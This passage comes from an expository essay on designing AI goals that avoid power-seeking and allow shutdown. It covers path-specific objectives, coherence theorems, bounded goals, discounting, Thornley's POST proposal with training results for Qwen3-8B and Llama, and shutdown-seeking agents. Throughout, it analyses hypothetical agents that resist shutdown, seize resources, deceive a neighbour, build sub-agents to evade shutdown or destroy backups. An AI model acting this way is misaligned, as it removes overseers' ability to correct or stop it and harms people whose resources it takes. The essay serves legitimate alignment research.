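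The same method might help with the neighbour's consent. If the designers treat the neighbour's desires as delicate, the agent can't gain by making the neighbour want to sell, but it can still offer a price that suits the neighbour's existing desires. The lie about a ban is harder to exclude, because the lie and an honest offer both work by changing what the neighbour believes. The designers would have to specify which beliefs the agent may influence.

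Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem. They note that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into parts, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. They also note that experiments usually can't measure the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental harm. In a simulated article recommender, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this change in their preferences without noticeably reducing the system's accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random. The method is safe only if the delicate part, here the users' preferences, can withstand unintended influence.

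### Would such a goal last?

Byrnes argued in 2021 that an AI that cares about humans staying in control would not deliberately remove that concern, although some people expect intelligent agents to stop caring how things are done and care only about results. The AI would reject a plan to remove the concern because the plan would score very badly on "the humans will remain in control". It would reject any plan to build a successor without the concern for the same reason. Byrnes accepts that this doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident.

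In *Foom & Doom 2*, he replies to three arguments that AI systems will end up caring only about results.

The first is that such systems will outcompete the others. Byrnes expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks it could do so without caring only about results. He points out that the mathematician John von Neumann also cared about things other than results, but that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of him could still stop any rival from emerging. This may show that an AI with a mixed goal can survive competition, but it does little to show that the AI would leave resources alone, because an AI that prevents all rivals for ever has already taken an enormous amount of power.

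According to the second argument, the AI's preferences about results will override its other preferences as it reflects on what it wants. Byrnes hasn't seen a compelling version of this argument. He thinks people imagine "optimization pressure" as an outside force, when it comes from the AI's own efforts to get what it wants. He thinks they also picture the other preferences as rules that the AI resents, whereas someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one.

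The third argument is that training that selects for high reward may eventually produce systems that care only about getting reward. Byrnes finds this argument worrying, at least for rewards that depend only on the AI's outward behavior. He believes the human brain builds compassion with a different kind of reward, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward for an AI.

A reader of the 2025 post argued that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want this too, but an AI that is averse to committing murder *itself* need not pass the aversion on. The reader compared such an aversion to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop you from asking someone else to do it.

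In the fuel example, the "no theft by me" agent could build a robot to steal for it. If the robot's thefts don't count as the agent's own, this plan is worth 4 and leaving the fuel alone is worth 0. Byrnes replied that people's notion of responsibility covers such cases. By that notion, if you build a robot to murder your friend, you have still been a bad friend. He also suggested goals of the form "the world continuously keeps a certain property", which don't mention the agent and so pass easily to successors. The reader agreed that such goals would survive self-modification, but thought versions of responsibility with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences.

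That seems right, but "as little theft as possible" leads to policing for the same reason that it is easy to pass on, which is that it doesn't mention the agent. "The humans will remain in control" is a better goal, since an AI can't achieve it by taking control itself. The AI would still have a reason to stop other people or machines from seizing control, and it might want considerable resources for that.

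Another reader asked Byrnes for an exact utility function, arguing that one with the right properties might be so complicated that training would be unlikely to produce it. The reader also warned that an agent using different functions on different occasions would have a reason to modify itself.

The padlock example shows how this could happen. We could stop the agent stealing the padlock by having it care, at each moment, only about not stealing now. But today's agent would then have no objection to stealing fuel tomorrow. It would expect its scruples to return by then, so it could gain four units of fuel by deleting them today. If the agent instead cares equally about all its thefts, whenever they happen, it keeps its scruples but may steal the padlock. Byrnes correctly replied that the designers can put all the agent's preferences into a single utility function, but he agreed that he hadn't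 written one down.

### Does coherence favour goals about results?

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a result that helps test the idea that an agent with scruples is inconsistent and that a smarter agent would remove the inconsistency.

Their agent always knows the current state of the world, each action leads to one definite next state, and only the final state has any value. They show that some policies can't be optimal unless every final state is equally valuable.

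Suppose an agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can walk from either door to room A or room B. It goes to A when it enters by the front and to B when it enters by the side. If only the final room matters, going to A is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, and going to B is optimal only if B is at least as good as A. The agent's behaviour is therefore optimal only if the rooms are equally good.

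The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it:

Vₜ(s) = the highest Vₜ₊₁(s′) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step

Suppose the agent can move to x or y from two different states, and chooses x from one and y from the other. Then x and y must have the same value, and so must the final states that the agent reaches from them. If conflicts like this link all the final states in a chain, they must all be equally valuable. If they don't, some unequal set of values makes the policy optimal. ∎

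The proof assumes that the agent doesn't care how it got to the room. A commenter gave an example in which the agent gets 3 points for walking straight ahead, which leads to room A from the front and to room B from the side. Both choices are then optimal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that any policy is optimal for some set of rewards if we can freely choose the rewards for earlier steps.

So an agent that burns fuel it finds in the woods but leaves identical fuel in the neighbour's shed isn't making a mistake. Its choices seem inconsistent only if we assume that it cares about nothing but the fuel. The theorem gives it no reason to start taking the neighbour's fuel.

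In the same comments, Byrnes discussed an agent that wants a ledger of past events to look a certain way on 1 January 2050. The agent could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, he thought we should regard the goal as a way of giving the agent preferences about its conduct, even though the goal is formally about a future state.

The theorem still has implications for agents with scruples. Wentworth and Lorell argue that coherence matters when an agent is trying to influence something far away and nothing it cares about is at stake in the meantime. The "no theft by me" agent is in this position whenever it can get fuel without stealing. If it wants a warm greenhouse in ten years, it has to mine, buy and store fuel as efficiently as an agent with no scruples would.

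One commenter still saw a large gap between having long-term plans for a resource and being a "hardcore optimizer" of it. This is fair for an agent with a single greenhouse, which will eventually be warm enough. But if the agent always has another greenhouse to heat, a rule against theft won't stop it from buying the fuel of its neighbour and everyone else.

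## Do goals with a limit on amount or time remove the incentive?

Many goals have a limit. An agent that only has to heat one greenhouse, for example, eventually has enough fuel. Or suppose an agent wants at least 100 paperclips to exist on 1 January 2050. Its utility is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, so a 101st paperclip adds no utility.

The Bit Universe has a simple equivalent. Region *a* starts as 0000, the agent has no energy, and it wants at least two 1s in region *a* at the end. It can reach its maximum utility without region *h* by burning the other two bits in region *a*. As when region *a* started as 1111, Theorem 1 applies but Theorem 2 doesn't, so the agent may burn region *h* but doesn't have to. Even the slightest aversion to burning region *h* would make the agent leave it intact. If the target is three 1s, however, every optimal strategy burns at least two bits of region *h*.

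### When the agent can't be sure of success

The regional model contains no chance, so the following example is not from Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Suppose the agent's own resources give it a 0.99 probability of having its 100 paperclips on the date, and the resources in region i would raise this to 0.999, perhaps by letting it build a spare factory. The agent's expected utility is its probability of success, so region i is worth 0.009 to it. Every optimal strategy then takes those resources, unless taking them carries a penalty of at least 0.009. An aversion that only breaks ties no longer prevents this, because the options are not tied.

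Further backups keep adding something, but less each time. Suppose each factory has an independent 90% chance of producing the paperclips.

| Factories | Probability of success | Gain from the last factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

The agent always wants another factory if building one carries no penalty, but it stops at three if each one reduces its utility by 0.001. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may value the thousandth factory as much as the first, so a small penalty won't stop it. The incentive remains under a limited goal, but it can be weak enough for a modest penalty to outweigh.

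Retaliation could be such a drawback. In the earlier example, only a risk above 50% deterred the agent. Here a 1% risk that the inhabitants of region i destroy all the paperclips is enough, because it lowers the agent's probability of success to 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", meaning it carries out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the plan that leaves region i alone (0.99) and the plan that strips it (0.999) are both acceptable, so the agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the second.

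If an agent accepts any plan that meets a threshold, its choice depends on how it searches. An agent that considers small, familiar plans first will probably stop before it considers stripping region i. One that picks at random from all the acceptable plans may well strip the region if most of those plans involve extra resources. The choice also depends on the threshold, and the agent can only meet a threshold of 0.995 by stripping region i.

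Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would be safe, because building a powerful sub-agent that pursues the goal is a sure way to pass the threshold. The sub-agent could be a maximiser, which would not stop at 0.95.

Designers could tell the satisficer to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. That would remove the incentive in this example, as long as they could measure resource use, including use by any sub-agents. But the safety would then come mostly from the measure, which is the difficult part.

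### Cautious agents

Risk aversion is a different kind of limit. Suppose an agent has 100 paperclips and values them by the square root of their number. It can attempt a robbery that would leave it with either 300 paperclips or none, with equal probability. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would attempt it, since 150 is more than 100. The risk-averse agent declines, because the robbery has an expected value of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, while keeping its 100 paperclips has a value of √100, or 10.

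But suppose a fire has a 10% chance of destroying all 100 paperclips. To remove the risk, the first agent would give up at most 10 paperclips, while the cautious agent would give up as many as 19 (because √81 = 0.9 × √100). So caution makes an agent less willing to gamble for resources and more willing to give up resources for security. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a catastrophic state that an agent can't leave. An agent trying to avoid such a state has a reason to build up a reserve.

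### Deadlines and discounting

A time limit works best at removing the incentive to acquire resources that take a long time to yield a net gain. Suppose building a solar panel uses 10 units of energy, and the panel produces 1 unit at every later step. An agent that cares only about the next 8 steps loses 2 units by building it, while one that cares about the next 30 gains 20.

Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed deadline. An agent with a discount factor of γ values a unit of energy t steps from now at γᵗ. If the panel lasts for ever, its output is worth

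γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

This is 9 if γ is 0.9, so the agent doesn't build the panel, and 19 if γ is 0.95, so it does. Building and not building are equally good when γ is 10/11, or about 0.91.

In the Bit Universe, only a very short deadline protects region *h*. When region *a* starts as 0000, region *h* doesn't affect the number of 1s in region *a* until the fourth step, so the agent needs region *h* if the deadline is four steps but not if it is three. Impatience can push an agent towards theft and away from investment, because stealing fuel from a neighbour's shed may provide energy sooner than building a solar panel.

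Discounting also weakens punishment. Suppose stealing fuel is worth 4 now and leads to a fine of 10 twenty steps later. With a γ of 0.99, the fine counts as about 8.2 and deters the agent. With a γ of 0.9, it counts as only 1.2, which is too little to deter the agent.

Patience also matters for avoiding shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends Turner and Tadepalli's counting rule to the goals that fit an agent's training. If the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of states that the agent can keep returning to.

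Suppose being off gives a reward of 0.2 per step, starting immediately, while another state gives 1 per step but takes ten unrewarded steps to reach. The agent stays on only if it is patient enough that γ¹⁰ is above 0.2, which means a γ above about 0.85.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the further assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. An AI system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

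Dalrymple has proposed utility functions with a time bound, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. Until then, it could still want resources and resist an early shutdown. It also wouldn't care about any effects it left behind.

### No preference about when shutdown comes

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes a more unusual limit, which is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal.

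Consider three histories:

- a short one with 1 paperclip
- a short one with 2 paperclips
- a long one with 5 paperclips

A POST-agent that likes paperclips always chooses the second history over the first. It chooses at random between the long history and either of the short ones, which is what Thornley means by lacking a preference.

No single utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the long history the same number as each of the two short ones, so the short ones would have equal numbers. But the agent prefers the second short history to the first, so the second must have a higher number.

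The agent has no preference between a short history and a long one, and adding a paperclip to one of them doesn't change that. If the agent were indifferent in the ordinary sense, the extra paperclip would settle the choice, just as an extra £10 would settle your choice between two holidays you were indifferent between. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

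One worry is that an agent like this would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, whatever it does, so each of its real options gives some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown. Options can then differ in how likely they make each length and in how well the agent does given that length.

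The proposal is meant to make the agent ignore how likely each trajectory length is. Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the staff to rig the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between trajectory lengths won't give anything up to make some lengths more likely, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

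### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality settles a choice only if one option is at least as good as the other at every length, and better at one or more. Neutrality+ extends it to other choices. Let Xᵢ be what option X gives the agent if the i-th possible length comes about, and let uᵢ be the agent's utility function for histories of that length. Suppose X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

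u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ) > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + … + uₙ(Yₙ)

An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent leaves the probabilities out.

Besides Neutrality, the result needs these conditions:

- Among options with one fixed length, the agent meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- Its preferences are transitive.
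- Replacing part of a gamble with something the agent likes equally, without changing the probabilities of the lengths, makes no difference to it.
- The utility functions for different lengths share a common scale. The designers set this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose X is worth 5 if shutdown comes early and 1 if it comes late, while Y is worth 2 if early and 3 if late. Neither is better at both lengths. Option A makes the two lengths equally likely and is worth 4.8 if shutdown comes early and 0.9 if it comes late. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to A.

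Because the lengths in A are equally likely and share a scale, the agent doesn't mind moving 2.2 units of utility from one to the other, which gives 2.6 and 3.1. That beats Y at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to Y, again by Neutrality. By transitivity, it prefers X to Y. The same method works whenever X has the higher sum. ∎

### What the agent still wants

In Thornley's main example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it.

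| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Sum | Expected number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a POST-agent allows it, because resisting would leave the agent with one fewer paperclip at each trajectory length.

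By the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to take resources. Suppose an agent in the Bit Universe wants 1s in region *a*, doesn't care about region *h*, and may be shut down after either three steps or five. If it burns region *h*, it can have two 1s by step three and four 1s by step five. If it doesn't, it can have only two by either step. Burning region *h* is equally good if shutdown comes after three steps and better if it comes after five, so Neutrality itself requires the agent to burn it.

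Thornley wants agents to keep this kind of motive because it lets them make long-term investments. If one action earns $1 now and another earns $3 at the next step, the first action's sum is 2, because its dollar counts at both lengths, and the second's is 3, so the agent invests.

POST can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. Honest work earns $100 on average, compared with $3 for stealing. A POST-agent still steals, because stealing leaves it $1 richer than honest work would at each length.

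Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This reply is reasonable if the theft does little harm, but some resources are hard to give back.

The agent also keeps a motive to protect itself from everything except shutdown. A robot wrecked by a car hasn't received a shutdown signal, so the accident doesn't change the length of its trajectory. A robot crossing a road will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic, and it may want armour and spare parts.

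### When resisting costs nothing

These arguments assume that an agent gives something up by resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since it could have spent the same time and energy on its goals. An agent with a limited goal could be an exception. If it has its 100 paperclips and nothing could make them safer, it has no other use for its energy, so Neutrality doesn't stop it from guarding its off-switch. Uncertainty about whether the paperclips are safe helps prevent this, because an agent that always sees a use for one more backup factory always gives something up by resisting.

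An agent may also prevent its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several buttons in different places would make such an accident unlikely to prevent shutdown, though an agent that takes over a lot of land might cover them all.

An agent that can commit itself in advance poses a further problem. Suppose it will soon learn whether a late shutdown would be profitable, and it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. With the robot, a larger share of late shutdowns are profitable. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33 if shutdown comes late, and leaves them at $2 if it comes early. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects such robots to be expensive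 or obvious enough for people to deal with them.

A POST-agent will build other sub-agents if they help it at each trajectory length, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that those sub-agents won't resist shutdown themselves. Thornley answers that the easiest sub-agent to make is an exact copy, which would have the same preferences. The agent also wouldn't use extra resources to hide what it was doing from people who might shut it down.

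### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves from square to square (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the work to neural networks, including two language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

In one gridworld, the game ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in either case, but a coin worth 4 only in the longer game. It plays the same grid 32 times, and coins bring less reward the more often it has chosen the same length. It does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can each time.

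The researchers trained the agents for 100 million steps and then tested them on new grids. Agents trained with either of two algorithms collected about 74% of the coin value available at the length they had chosen, which was 11% or 18% more than agents with an ordinary reward collected, depending on the algorithm. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77, where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often.

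For the language models, the team wrote 2,048 prompts that each offered a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. They used 500 prompts about unfamiliar tasks to test whether the models chose randomly between the two good options. In another 500 prompts, the models could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

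| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no choices about giving something up to delay shutdown, so the models generalised, but an average of 30% or 23% is still well above zero. *Towards shutdownable agents* also reports that Llama learned something a little different from Neutrality, because it became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. Qwen came closer to the theory and was nearly indifferent when delaying shutdown required no sacrifice.

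Both models are small and were answering multiple-choice questions. The experiments don't test whether neutral agents gather fewer resources, and the theory gives no reason to expect that they would.

### Is neutrality worth the price?

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents much less useful, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax: whether or not you are going to be jailed for tax evasion, you'd be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

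Even if pressing the button in a gridworld would give the agent enough time to collect a thousand more coins, a perfectly neutral agent would press it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count the missed coins, because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in the episode length it chose.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a stranger asks for $10 to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake if you would rather lose $10 than your windscreen. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one, so refusing isn't a mistake by its own standards.

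That defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad objects to what its users lose. The loss seems tolerable if people can decide for themselves to let a useful agent run longer. It is worse if the agent often has to choose between safe and risky ways of working, since it will ignore the risk of getting itself shut down.

Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. A dog may want to eat something disgusting from the pavement and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI system that would rather keep working may want to stop when someone urgently asks it to, either because it respects the request or because it takes it as evidence that something is wrong.

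*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that an agent whose utility is the sum of one term for its action and another for the outcome can be both shutdownable and useful only if the value of the action depends on the context. This makes training difficult, because data that leave out the context will teach the agent to value the action the same in every context.

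### Goals of being shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down, so that it does useful work only as a means to that end. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops the idea as a failsafe. People make it hard for the agent to shut itself down, and promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. An agent too weak to get past the obstacles has to do the job, while one much more capable than anybody expected gets past them and switches itself off.

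*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier version by Martin and colleagues, in which being off has a reward of 0 and every other state has a negative reward. For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step it runs. If it can reach its off-switch, it presses the switch immediately and has no use for resources, but it also does no useful work for anyone.

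An agent that aims to be shut down, but must first make 100 paperclips, has a reason to want whatever speeds up the work. If it loses one point for each step before shutdown, and the job would take 50 steps with its own fuel but only 20 with its neighbour's, then the neighbour's fuel is worth 30 points to it. Unlike an agent that wants endless paperclips, it has no further use for fuel once the job is done.

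The agent may also have an incentive to prevent anyone from restarting it. Suppose that if it shuts down now, there is a 5% chance that somebody will restart it and run it for 1,000 steps. At one point per step, its expected loss is 50 points. If it could spend 20 steps destroying every backup and then shut down safely, it would lose only 20 points, so it would destroy the backups first. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* warns of more drastic behavior, such as blowing up the world to make sure the agent is off, or first releasing other powerful AI systems to check that it has succeeded.

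Training could also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that should want to shut down but has learned to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps, and anything that kept it running would be useful to it.
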